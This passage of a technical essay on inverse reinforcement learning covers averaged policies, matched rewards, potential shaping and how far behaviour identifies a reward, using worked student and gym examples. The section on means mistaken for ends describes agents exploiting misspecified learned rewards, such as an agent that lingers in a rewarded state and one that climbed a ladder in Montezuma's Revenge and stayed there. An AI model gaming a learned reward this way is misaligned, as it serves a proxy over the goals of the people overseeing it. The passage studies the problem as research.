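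The argument applies regardless of why the agent's choices vary, so it covers most of the inconsistent agents in the previous section. For example, the resolute gym-goers exercise if they bought their membership but go home if they got it free. If a fifth of them get a free membership, the averaged policy for members is to exercise with probability 0.8, even though no member chooses at random.

The proof requires that the mood affect the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the student's idle days are rainy ones, and the rain also stops the bus to the library on half of them. The student still sets out on 60% of days, but now arrives on 52.5% and works on 42%, so they work on 80% of the days they arrive. A second student who had the same 60% chance of setting out and 80% chance of working on arrival, whatever the weather, would arrive on only 45% of days and work on 36%, because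 they would set out more often on days when the bus might not come. An observer who can see the weather can solve the problem by adding it to the state. Otherwise, the averaged policy will give wrong predictions, and the record of states and actions may not show why.

### What averaging discards

Within a single day, an observer could not distinguish the student from someone who followed the averaged policy. Both stay at home on 40% of days, go and work on 43.5%, and go and browse on 16.5%. If the student's mood each morning is independent of the last, the same is true over any sequence of days.

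If each mood lasts two days, a diligent student works on both days with probability 0.81², or 0.656, and an idle one with probability 0.06², or 0.004. The average is 0.330, but the averaged policy gives 0.435², or 0.189, because it treats the two days as independent.

| Over two days, the student works on | With a two-day mood | With the averaged policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both days | 0.330 | 0.189 |
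| One day | 0.210 | 0.492 |
| Neither day | 0.460 | 0.319 |

The expected number of working days is 0.87 in both columns, and the expected total of any reward that adds up from step to step is also the same in both. But if the student needs two days in a row to finish an essay, the averaged policy understates their chance of finishing it by more than 40%. Under the averaged policy, the student would also usually do something in between, which is actually the least likely outcome. Hazan and colleagues explain the general reason, which is that when an agent picks a policy at random and keeps to it, its actions are no longer independent of one another given the states, as they always are under a stationary policy.

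An observer can recover some of this by including more of the past in the state. Suppose the state on the second day includes whether the student worked on the first. Under the averaged policy, the student then works on the second day with probability 0.76 if they worked on the first and 0.19 if they didn't, which reproduces the first column of the table exactly. But every extra day of memory multiplies the number of states, leaving fewer observations of each. How much history to include depends on what the observer wants to predict. Predicting the number of busy desks requires none, but predictions about the essay require at least one day.

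Averaging also discards the moods. A different student might have three moods and be completely predictable in each, staying at home on 40% of days, going and working on 43.5%, and going and browsing on 16.5%. This student has the same occupancy measure as the original one, but has no mood in which they are likely but not certain to work. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove something similar for a wide class of problems that are sure to end. With $n$ rewards, a random choice at the start among at most $n + 1$ fixed plans (stationary policies with no randomness) can match any policy's expected totals for all $n$ rewards at once. The number of days worked is a single reward, so two plans can match it if the student goes and works on 43.5% of days and stays at home on the rest.

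### When there is no typical behaviour to match

An observer can compute an averaged policy for almost any record, even one with no typical behaviour. Suppose the student's chance of a diligent day rises steadily from 0 in January to 1 in December. Over the year they still work on 43.5% of days, but that is about 25% of days in the first half and 62% in the second. If they stay diligent, they will work on 81% of days the next year. The 43.5% correctly summarises the year but is a poor guide to individual months or to the future. A different start date would also have produced a different averaged policy, and the observer has no reason to prefer either one.

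Even without drift, a record may be too short. Syed and colleagues note that the error in an estimate of the expert's totals falls as the observer sees more trajectories and follows each for longer. The error falls more slowly when moods last longer. If the student's mood is set at random each morning, 100 days of observation give the share of working days with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If each mood lasts 50 days, the same record contains only two moods, and the standard error is about 27 points. In half of such records, both moods are the same, and the observer would conclude that the student works on about 81% of days or about 6%, depending on the mood. With 50-day moods, the observer would need about eight years of records to match the precision that 100 days give when the mood is set daily.

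Rare actions create another difficulty. In more than a quarter of weeks, a student with a new mood each morning never browses at the library. An observer who matched such a week exactly would conclude that the student never browses at all. Ho and Ermon point out that this problem is much worse in large environments, where a finite record leaves most entries of the occupancy measure at exactly zero. Exact matching would then forbid the learner from doing anything the expert hadn't been seen to do. They therefore prefer a looser match that penalises differences between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures instead of ruling them out.

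More data won't help if the frequencies never settle. Suppose the student has one diligent day, then two idle days, then four diligent days, then eight idle ones, with each run twice as long as the last. However long the observer waits, the share of diligent days so far keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds, and the share of working days between about 31% and 56%. Discounting produces a single answer because later days count for less and less, but that answer depends on γ and on which run the student was in when the record began.

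A subtler problem is that long-run frequencies may settle without matching those of any stationary policy. Suppose the student can move permanently to another town. On the first day they toss a coin to decide whether to move at once or never. On average, they spend half of their days in each town over the long run. No stationary policy gives this average, because it would fix the same chance of moving for every day in the first town. If that chance is above zero, the student eventually moves for good, and otherwise they never move. Strauch and Veinott cite a 1964 result of Derman's that fits this case: for long-run averages, it is enough to consider policies that choose at random, at the start, among deterministic stationary rules.

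With discounting, the theorem applies to the move as well. If γ = 0.9, the student following the averaged policy has about a 9% chance of moving on each day they are still in the old town. This policy reproduces the discounted time they spend in each town. But it describes somebody who might move on any day, whereas the real student leaves either on the first day or never.

### One person over time, or many people at once

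The student's 43.5% could also come from a large group of people whose preferences never change. Suppose half of a university's students are always diligent and the other half are always idle. On any given day, 60% of them go to the library and 43.5% work. An observer who pools their records gets exactly the averaged policy from before. The theorem applies whether a person is diligent or idle for a day or for life.

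The librarian who decides how many desks to provide can rely on the average, because only the total matters. A tutor who advises the students one at a time can't, because each student works on either 81% or 6% of days and none works on 43.5%. A long enough record of one student will converge to the average if that student's moods come and go, but if the moods are permanent, observing the student for longer won't bring the record any closer to it. A tutor with several days of records for each student could begin to tell the two cases apart.

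Pooling also requires that the same choices have the same chances of leading to each outcome for everyone. If the idle students tended to live further from the library and were more likely to miss the bus, their character would affect where they ended up other than through their choices, and the theorem would fail as it did with the rain.

The observer also has to decide how much weight each person gets. Suppose every diligent student keeps a diary for 30 days, and every idle student gives up after 10. Three quarters of the pooled days then come from diligent students, and students worked on 62% of the pooled days. To get back to 43.5%, the observer would have to average each student's days first and then average over the students.

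## Constructing one reward that reproduces it

The averaged policy gives the frequency of each action in each state. The next step is to construct a reward that reproduces these frequencies. Cao and colleagues prove that almost any stationary policy is soft-optimal for some reward, and they give a formula for it. The formula needs only the policy and the environment's dynamics, so it applies however inconsistent the agent is.

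### The existence theorem

Let π be a stationary policy in which every action has a positive probability in every state, and let γ be below 1. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and define the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

The theorem states that π is the soft-optimal policy for $f$ and that $v(s)$ is the policy's value at state $s$, including entropy bonuses.

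The proof is mostly substitution. Suppose for the moment that the agent does value each state at $v(s)$. In the Q-value of an action, the terms in $v(s')$ then cancel, which leaves

$$Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$$

In the softmax formula, $\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$ is then $\pi(a|s)$ times a factor that is the same for every action. Normalizing cancels this factor, so the formula gives $\pi$. A soft-optimal agent's value for a state is $\lambda \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$, which equals $v(s)$ here, as assumed.

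Only one set of values, $v$, satisfies these equations. Suppose a second set also did, and let $D$ be its largest difference from $v$ in any state. The Q-values then differ by at most $\gamma D$, because $\gamma$ multiplies the value of the next state. Kang proves that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so the state values also differ by at most $\gamma D$. Therefore $D \le \gamma D$, which is possible only if $D$ is zero.

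In an episode with a fixed last step, γ can be 1. Cao and colleagues give a version of the construction for this case that works backwards from the last step. The reward may have to depend on the step as well as the state. The student in the previous section is at home only at the first step and at the library only at the second, so there the reward can depend on the state alone.

A matched reward therefore exists for any agent that has an averaged policy, as long as the agent sometimes takes each action. The observer computes the occupancy measure, normalizes it to get the averaged policy, and applies the formula. Since $v$ can be anything, there are always many matched rewards.

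### The student's matched reward

The student goes to the library with probability 0.6 and, once there, works with probability 0.725. We set λ = 1, use no discounting, and choose $v$ so that staying at home and browsing both have a reward of 0.

The calculation starts at the library because the day ends there. The formula gives browsing a reward of log 0.275 + $v$(library), which is zero if $v$(library) is 1.291. Working then has a reward of log 0.725 + 1.291 = 0.969. At home, staying has a reward of zero if $v$(home) is −log 0.4, or 0.916. Going to the library therefore has a reward of log 0.6 − 1.291 + 0.916 = −0.886.

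These numbers are quick to check. When every action's outcome is certain, as here, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 chooses each possible day with probability proportional to the exponential of that day's total reward.

| Day | Total reward | Exponential | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Go and browse | −0.886 | 0.4125 | 16.5% |
| Go and work | −0.886 + 0.969 = 0.084 | 1.0875 | 43.5% |

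The reward of −0.886 for going to the library doesn't show that the student dislikes the journey, because part of it offsets an entropy bonus that comes from the model. A soft-optimal agent values the library at 1.291, of which 0.703 is the expected reward from working and 0.588 is the entropy bonus for having a choice to make there. If the reward for going were zero, the agent would go on 78% of days. The −0.886 lowers this to the observed 60%.

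### Averaging the moods' rewards

An observer who knew the student's two moods could apply the formula to each mood separately, again setting staying and browsing to zero. The average of the two resulting rewards would not be a matched reward.

| Reward | Going | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent mood | −0.105 | 2.197 |
| Idle mood | −1.070 | −1.386 |
| Average of the two moods | −0.588 | 0.405 |
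| Matched reward | −0.886 | 0.969 |

A soft-optimal agent with the averaged reward goes to the library on 58% of days and works on 60% of its visits. It therefore works on 34.9% of days, well short of the student's 43.5%.

Part of the error comes from giving the moods equal weight at the library, although diligent days account for three quarters of the visits. With the correct weights, the average reward for working would be 0.75 × 2.197 − 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.301, and the agent would work on 79% of its visits, which is now too many. The remaining error arises because differences in reward correspond to log-odds, and the average of two log-odds is not the log-odds of the average probability. Even someone who knew both of the student's rewards exactly would have to work out the behaviour in each mood, average the occupancy measures, and then compute a matched reward.

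### Ordinary optimality and actions never taken

If λ is zero, the entropy bonus disappears and the formula reduces to $f(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$, which does not depend on the policy. An ordinary optimal agent mixes two actions only if they are equally good, so a reward that makes the student's behaviour optimal must make working as good as browsing and going as good as staying. For example, it could give 1 for working, 1 for browsing, −1 for going and 0 for staying. But then every policy is optimal, including staying at home every day.

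Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero for everything has the same effect. If an agent takes each action at least some of the time, an observer who assumes ordinary optimality can find only rewards like these, which fit any behaviour.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the argument also works if the entropy bonus is replaced with another smooth, strongly convex function of the policy, although the recovered reward is then different. The argument doesn't work for an agent that always takes the best action, or does so except for an occasional random choice, because its action frequencies don't reflect how much better that action is.

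An action that the agent never takes in some state causes a related problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The observer can treat the action as unavailable in that state and apply the theorem to the remaining actions, but this may lead to bad predictions if the action is merely rare. Alternatively, the observer can replace the zero with a small probability. No finite reward gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a large enough penalty brings it as close to zero as the observer likes.

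The size of that penalty may depend more on the observer than on the agent. Suppose a student works during each of 100 visits to the library. Laplace's rule, a common correction for short records, adds one imaginary observation of each action, so browsing gets a probability of 1/102. Working must then be worth log 101, or about 4.6, more than browsing. After 1,000 visits without browsing, the difference is about 6.9, so the inferred preference for work has grown by half even though the student's habits haven't changed.

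### From a record to a reward

With two states, an observer can count choices and use the formula directly. In a large problem, the record of choices is too sparse for that, so researchers usually fit a reward that depends on a limited number of features.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, described in the first section, matches an expert's feature totals without needing the expert's reward. It doesn't produce a matched reward either, as a run on the student's record shows. The features are the number of trips and the number of working days, which average 0.6 and 0.435 per day, and the starting policy is to always stay at home. The algorithm first looks for the reward under which the student beats this policy by the widest margin. That reward gives positive weight to both going and working, so its optimal policy is to go and work every day. The algorithm then looks for a reward under which the student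 beats both policies. This one gives positive weight to going and an equal negative weight to working, so its optimal policy is to go and browse. Mixing the three policies, with 40% staying at home, 43.5% going and working, and 16.5% going and browsing, reproduces the student's totals exactly.

Abbeel and Ng prove a limit on the number of rounds needed to come within a given distance of the expert's totals, and this limit depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But each policy in the mixture is optimal for a different reward, and the last reward, which penalises work, would be a strange description of the student. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets each reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far.

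Ziebart, Maas and colleagues object that in larger problems many different mixtures have the right totals, and that Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing among them. Their method assigns a probability to every path the agent could take. Among the assignments with the right totals, it selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference between paths beyond what the totals require. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as in the table of the student's days. The constraints determine the reward weights. With trips and working days as the features, the weights are −0.886 and 0.969 respectively, so the method does find a matched reward here.

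The 2008 method handles actions with uncertain outcomes only approximately, by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey later replaced ordinary entropy with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices given what it has seen so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. A method that maximised this sum would favour an unreliable bus over a reliable one just because it is harder to predict where the passenger will end up. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and causal-entropy methods agree if the outcome of every action is certain.

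Ho and Ermon prove that if the reward can be any function of the state and action, the soft-optimal policy for the fitted reward has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. In their proof, the learner acts as randomly as possible subject to the constraint that it takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers for these constraints. If the learner works less often than the expert, the reward for working rises until the frequencies match.

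Computing all these quantities is impractical in a large environment, so Ho and Ermon use an adversarial method. One neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the learner's choices from the expert's, while the learner adjusts its policy to make this harder. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify the method as inverse reinforcement learning because the method doesn't recover a reward. Once the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, the discriminator can't tell them apart and gives the same output for every action, so its output can't serve as a matched reward. An observer who wants a matched reward would have to apply the formula to the learner's final policy.

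Researchers still use both approaches. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates Ho and Ermon's objective as minimising a distance between the two occupancy measures, minus an entropy bonus. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies causal entropy to games with so many players that each responds only to the crowd as a whole, and matches long-run averages of the expert's features instead of discounted totals. IQ-Learn, one of the more recent methods in Kang's lecture note, estimates Q-values directly, then recovers the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value.

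The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. The travellers presumably didn't all want the same thing from a route, so fitting one reward to their pooled trips is to some extent behaviour matching.

### The cost of too few features

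A reward that depends on only a few features may match the totals for those features and get everything else wrong. Suppose the observer records only whether the student worked, and uses a reward that depends only on that. A reward of 0.432 for working then matches the recorded 43.5% of working days exactly.

Although the model fitted its data perfectly, the same reward predicts that the student goes to the library on 71.8% of days, when the true figure is 60%. Staying at home and going to browse both have zero reward, so the model makes them equally likely, at about 28% each. The student actually stays at home on 40% of days and goes to browse on 16.5%.

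Ho and Ermon explain that when the reward is restricted to a certain form, and no reward of that form explains the expert's behaviour well, the learner won't reproduce that behaviour. This problem may be limited for a consistent expert. Abbeel and Ng prove that if the expert's true reward is close to, but not exactly, a weighted sum of the features, the learner's performance falls short by an amount proportional to the difference. This guarantee is hard to apply to an agent with shifting preferences, which has no single true reward for the features to approximate.

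### Whether the result is trivial

If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$. The student then goes to the library on 60% of days because going earns $\lambda \log 0.6$, and stays at home on 40% because staying earns $\lambda \log 0.4$. This choice of $v$ can make the existence theorem look trivial, because the reward only restates what the student does and doesn't explain what the student wants.

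A counting argument by Cao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but a policy contains only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. A reward therefore always has more numbers to adjust than there are independent probabilities to match. Even an agent that chose its actions at random would have a reward that reproduces its behavior.

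The objection is right about the theorem, which guarantees only that some reward matches the behaviour. The existence of such a reward is no evidence that the agent is pursuing anything, or that its preferences are stable. But a claim that a *simple* reward reproduces the behaviour could be false, and so could a claim that one reward works in several situations.

The taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues makes a claim of the first kind. Their model of the Pittsburgh road network has more than 300,000 road segments, but the reward depends on only 22 features of a route, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The researchers fitted a single set of weights for all 25 drivers to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route matched 79% of the real route's distance, and 53% of the predictions matched at least 90%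 of it. Rawat and Rust report a success rate of nearly 80% for this study, which is the average share of distance matched, not the share of trips predicted correctly. Always predicting the fastest route would have given 72% and 43%. The model with 22 features could have done worse than that baseline, so the result is evidence about what taxi drivers collectively respond to.

Requiring the reward to stay the same over time also means that there may be no reward that reproduces the agent's behavior. For example, no fixed reward reproduces the year-long drift described earlier, from 90% of rested mornings to 50%, unless the state includes the date. Cao and colleagues note more generally that an arbitrary policy over a fixed number of steps may not have a time-independent reward. They also show that if two agents face different environments or discount rates, there may be no single reward that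 explains both.

Even an unrestricted matched reward makes predictions beyond the data. Suppose the library removes its magazines, so that a student who goes there can only work. A copy of the student's old policy would still go on 60% of days. The matched reward rules out magazine days and leaves the relative odds of the other two kinds of day unchanged, so it predicts that the student will go on 0.435/(0.435 + 0.4), or 52%, of days. If the student in fact has two moods and is soft-optimal in each, they will go on 89% of diligent days and 8% of idle ones, or about 48% overall. The matched reward's prediction is then off by about 4 percentage points and the copied policy's by 12.

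### Components with different discount rates

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) contains a result that seems at first to contradict the existence theorem. In its example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

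| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no single reward based only on the current state and action can combine arbitrary objectives like these while meeting some mild conditions. The combined preferences must obey the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty, never reverse as time passes, take every objective into account, and rank two prospects equally whenever every objective ranks them equally. The axioms and the last condition imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values. Each term in that sum is discounted at its own rate, but preferences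 that never reverse need a common rate, so the conditions can all hold only if the discount factors are equal.

This doesn't rule out a matched reward, which only has to reproduce the agent's choices, not its objectives. Suppose the agent follows the softmax formula with λ = 1. Each day, the best plan that begins with play is worth 0.2 more than the best plan that begins with work, so the agent plays on 55% of days. A fixed reward of 0.2 for play and 0 for work reproduces this exactly, with any discount factor. But the life that maximizes this reward is endless play, which the agent itself values at 1.00.

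Pitis's own solution lets the reward depend on the past. After each step, it multiplies the weight on each objective by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and playing for one more day first would reduce this to 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. This adds only one number per objective to the state. However, the resulting reward describes a resolute agent, so an observer watching somebody who procrastinates every day would need the other kind of reward.

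### A reward for the naive gym member

The naive agent in the gym example procrastinates in a similar way. It buys a membership, for a reward of −1, and then goes home. A consistent agent with no discounting does the same if its rewards are 1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 10 for the benefits and 0 for going home. Buying and then going home is worth 1, going home at once is worth 0, and buying and then exercising is worth 1 − 16 + 10 = −5.

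With these rewards and λ = 1, a soft-optimal agent buys a membership only about 73% of the time. Multiplying every reward by ten raises this to more than 99.99%. The noisy version of the naive agent buys 73% of the time and, when it is a member, exercises 27% of the time. Its exact matched reward is 0.69 for buying and −1 for exercising and its benefits combined.

Both rewards are positive for buying, so they describe somebody who likes memberships and doesn't think exercise is worth the effort. The real agent dislikes paying and buys only because it expects to exercise. If the gym sold memberships while its equipment was out of use, the real agent would value one at −1 and usually go home, but an agent with either matched reward would still usually buy.

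## How far behaviour determines the reward

A matched reward for the naive gym member reproduces its behaviour at an ordinary gym but mispredicts it at a gym whose equipment is out of use. This is partly because a policy never determines a unique reward. Skalse (2025) notes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can do the same thing for different reasons. If the agent is soft-optimal, an observer can work out exactly how much about the reward remains undetermined, when that matters, and which further observations would determine it.

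### One free number for each state

A policy for $n$ states and $k$ actions leaves $n$ of the reward's $nk$ numbers free, by the counting argument in the previous section. These are the state values $v(s)$, which the existence theorem lets the observer choose. Nothing else is free, because Cao and colleagues prove that only one reward fits a given policy and a given $v$.

The student who may go to the library has two states and two actions in each, so two numbers are free. Here are two of the student's matched rewards, with λ = 1:

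| Choice of $v$ | Stay | Go | Browse | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in both states | −0.916 | −0.511 | −1.291 | −0.322 |
| 0.916 at home, 1.291 at the library | 0 | −0.886 | 0 | 0.969 |

The individual numbers look different, but the second reward gives every possible day 0.916 more than the first. Under both, a day of going and working is worth 0.084 more than a day at home. In the original environment, any two matched rewards give the same difference in value between one way of behaving and another.

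They therefore also make the same predictions about what happens if the student loses an option. The earlier prediction that 52% of days would include a trip if the library removed its magazines doesn't depend on the choice of $v$.

All of this assumes that the observer knows λ. Doubling λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know λ can't determine the scale of the reward either.

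### Potential shaping

Suppose two matched rewards come from $v_1$ and $v_2$, and write $w$ for $v_2 - v_1$. Subtracting one reward from the other gives

$$f_2(s,a) - f_1(s,a) = w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, w(s')$$

The second reward adds $w(s)$ for acting in $s$ and subtracts the discounted average of $w$ over the states where the action can lead. The $w$ added on the next step cancels the subtracted amount on average, so over a whole life the only $w$ term left is that of the starting state, which the agent can't influence.

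This kind of change is called potential shaping. Cao and colleagues credit it to Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Upsilon(s') - \Upsilon(s)$ to a reward, for any function $\Upsilon$, leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment. Their rewards may also depend on the next state, $s'$. The formula above is the average of the added term over next states, with $\Upsilon = -w$.

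For an ordinary optimal agent, shaping is only part of the ambiguity. An observer could also double every reward, or raise the reward for the best action in some state, without changing the optimal policy. Either change would alter how often a soft-optimal agent takes each action, so for that agent the averaged form of shaping accounts for all the ambiguity. However, the averaged form is only guaranteed to preserve behaviour in the environment used to compute the average. If an action starts to lead somewhere else, the adjustment to its reward will be out of date.

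### Predictions in a changed environment

Suppose the bus to the library starts breaking down half the time, and a breakdown ends the student's day. The two matched rewards in the table would then lead to different behaviour.

With $v = 0$, being at the library is worth 0 to a soft-optimal agent, so the student still sets out on 60% of days, however often the bus arrives. With the other reward, being at the library is worth 1.291, but the student now gets there only half of the time. Going is worth −0.886 + 1.291/2 = −0.240, against 0 for staying, so the student sets out on 44% of days.

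For a general $v$, the log-odds of setting out are 0.405 − $v$(library)/2. The probability of setting out is therefore 17% when $v$(library) is 4 and 92% when it is −4. A perfect record of the student's old behaviour thus gives no information about how often they will set out when the bus is unreliable.

Choosing the reward with $v = 0$ amounts to copying the student. Every state is worth 0 under this reward whatever the transitions are, so it always predicts that the agent will keep its old policy.

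An observer could try to avoid the disagreement by letting the reward depend on whether the student arrives. If the penalty for reaching the library applied only on arrival, both rewards would predict 60%. But the old record contains no breakdowns, so the observer would have to guess how the student feels about them.

A new discount factor causes the same problem as a new bus service. If γ fell from 1 to 0.5, the library would again count for half as much, and the two predictions would be the same 60% and 44%. Cao and colleagues connect the problem with the Lucas critique in economics, according to which people change their decision rules when regulations change, so a model of the old decision rules can't predict the effect of new regulations.

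### Means mistaken for ends

The choice of $v$ determines how much of an action's appeal comes from immediate reward and how much from what the action leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

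They say that a learned reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, up to a constant and a positive scale, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

for some β above 0 and at most 1. Here $r$ is the true reward for being in a state, and $V_*$ is the state's value under the optimal policy, measured relative to the long-run average reward.

Their example shows how much harm this can do. An agent starts in a common state. Even when it tries to leave, it has only a small probability of succeeding at each step. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, collects a large prize, and returns to the common state. With a prize of 100 and a 1% chance of leaving, each round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because people like to see the agent there. The agent can stay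 in that state indefinitely, so it does, earning 5 per step under the learned reward and −1 under the true one, the worst average possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this result if the prize is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

Conflation does much more harm than potential shaping, even though both reward an agent for reaching valuable states. Shaping takes this reward back when the agent moves on, and an agent that lingers gains nothing, but under a conflated reward the agent receives it again at every step. A matched reward can't have this fault in the environment where the observer fitted it, because its soft-optimal policy there is the observed one, but it can in other environments. For example, the naive gym member's matched reward is positive for buying, so a helper that acted on it would have reason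 to keep buying memberships at a gym with no limit on purchases.

Marklund and colleagues trace conflation to a common method of reward learning, in which people see pairs of short clips of behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip. If they also consider where each clip ends, and each clip is a single step, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy describes an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on people's choices between clips climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. To fix this, Van Roy suggests learning a reward and a value function together, and scoring each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state.

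### Two environments or two discount factors

Watching the agent in a second environment can show which value function is correct. For example, the self-employed person from the first section works on 88% of rested mornings and 12% of tired ones, so the log-odds of working are 2 and −2. One explanation is that working is worth 2 more than idling when rested and 2 less when tired, and the person doesn't mind waking up tired. Another is that working is worth 3 more when rested and 1 less when tired, but waking up tired lowers the discounted value by 1.

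Suppose that on the last morning before a holiday, the person chooses as though γ were 0, because being tired the next day won't matter. The first explanation predicts no change, while the second predicts that they will work on 95% of these mornings if rested and 27% if tired.

If the observer sees 95% and 27%, they can recover the rewards up to a constant. The log-odds have risen by 1, so tomorrow's tiredness normally lowers the value of working by 1. With γ = 0.5, a rested morning must therefore be worth 2 more than a tired one. Idling leads to a rested morning from either state, so the values of the two states differ by the difference in the reward for idling plus log(0.88/0.12). The log term is already 2, so idling must have the same reward in both states. If that reward is 0, working has a reward of 3 when rested and −1 when tired. The true rewards were each 1 higher, at 1 for idling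 and 4 and 0 for working. No behaviour can reveal this constant here, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes the policy.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward, but the first has discount factor γ and transitions $T$, and the second has $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde T$. The pair is *value-distinguishing* if the equations

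$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s'|s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

hold only when at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. In other words, no change to the reward, apart from a constant, is a form of shaping in both settings at once. The two policies then either fix the reward up to a constant or have no common reward at all.

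They tested this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost exactly but were not the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward, up to a constant, from all six random starting points. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as before.

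The discount factors in the two settings have to differ enough. In the holiday example, the observer divides the change in log-odds by the difference between the discount factors, which is 0.5, so any error in the measured change doubles. If the discount factors were 0.5 and 0.45, the difference would be 0.05 and the error would grow twentyfold.

A single agent with a deadline can supply both settings. Cao and colleagues show that the way an agent's behaviour changes as a known final step approaches can also fix a time-independent reward up to a constant. This requires an environment where the agent's actions can sufficiently vary the time it spends in each state. It fails, for instance, if the agent always alternates between two groups of states, because adding $c$ to every reward in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every reward in the other would not affect any choice.

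The observer could instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. This removes much of the freedom, but such a reward may not exist. For the self-employed person, each action leads to the same kind of morning from either state. A reward that depended only on the state would therefore give the same log-odds of working whether the person was rested or tired, but the actual log-odds are 2 and −2.

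### When no common reward exists

The two-setting theorem assumes that both policies come from the same reward. An agent with shifting preferences may have no such reward, and the data can sometimes show this. In the holiday example, one reward can explain both kinds of morning only if the log-odds of working rise by the same amount in both states. Larger problems have more conditions to meet. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 equations for 20 unknown state values. One combination of the unknowns is only a constant, so the equations need to fix only 19 values, which leaves 31 conditions as checks.

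An agent can fail the test even if nothing about its moods differs between the two settings. Suppose the person is ambitious on two mornings out of three, at random, and indifferent on the third. When they are rested, working is worth 4 more than idling in an ambitious mood and no more than idling in an indifferent one. When they are tired, it is always worth 1 less. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and the same reward for idling throughout, they work on the following shares of mornings:

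| Morning | Ordinary | Last before a holiday | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 72% | 82% | 0.56 |
| Tired | 12% | 27% | 1.00 |

The rises differ, so no single reward explains both columns, though each column has matched rewards of its own. The moods and their odds are the same throughout. The mismatch arises because averaging over moods turns a shift of 1 in each mood's log-odds into a smaller shift in the average.

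Failing the test therefore rules out a single soft-optimal reward, assuming that the observer has the correct transitions and discount factors and that the gap is too large to be chance. It doesn't show what is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence. Suppose a person with one steady reward also becomes keener to work just before a holiday, so that working gains 0.5 in both states. The log-odds then rise by 1.5 in both, and the person still passes the test. But the observer would conclude that a rested morning is worth 3 more than a tired one, when the true figure is 2, and wrongly infer that the person enjoys idling more when rested than when tired.

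### What inconsistent discounting leaves open

Skalse and Abate ask how much an observer can learn about an agent whose plans reverse over time. They assume that the problem is episodic and the observer knows the agent's discounting, its temperature and whether it is naive or sophisticated.

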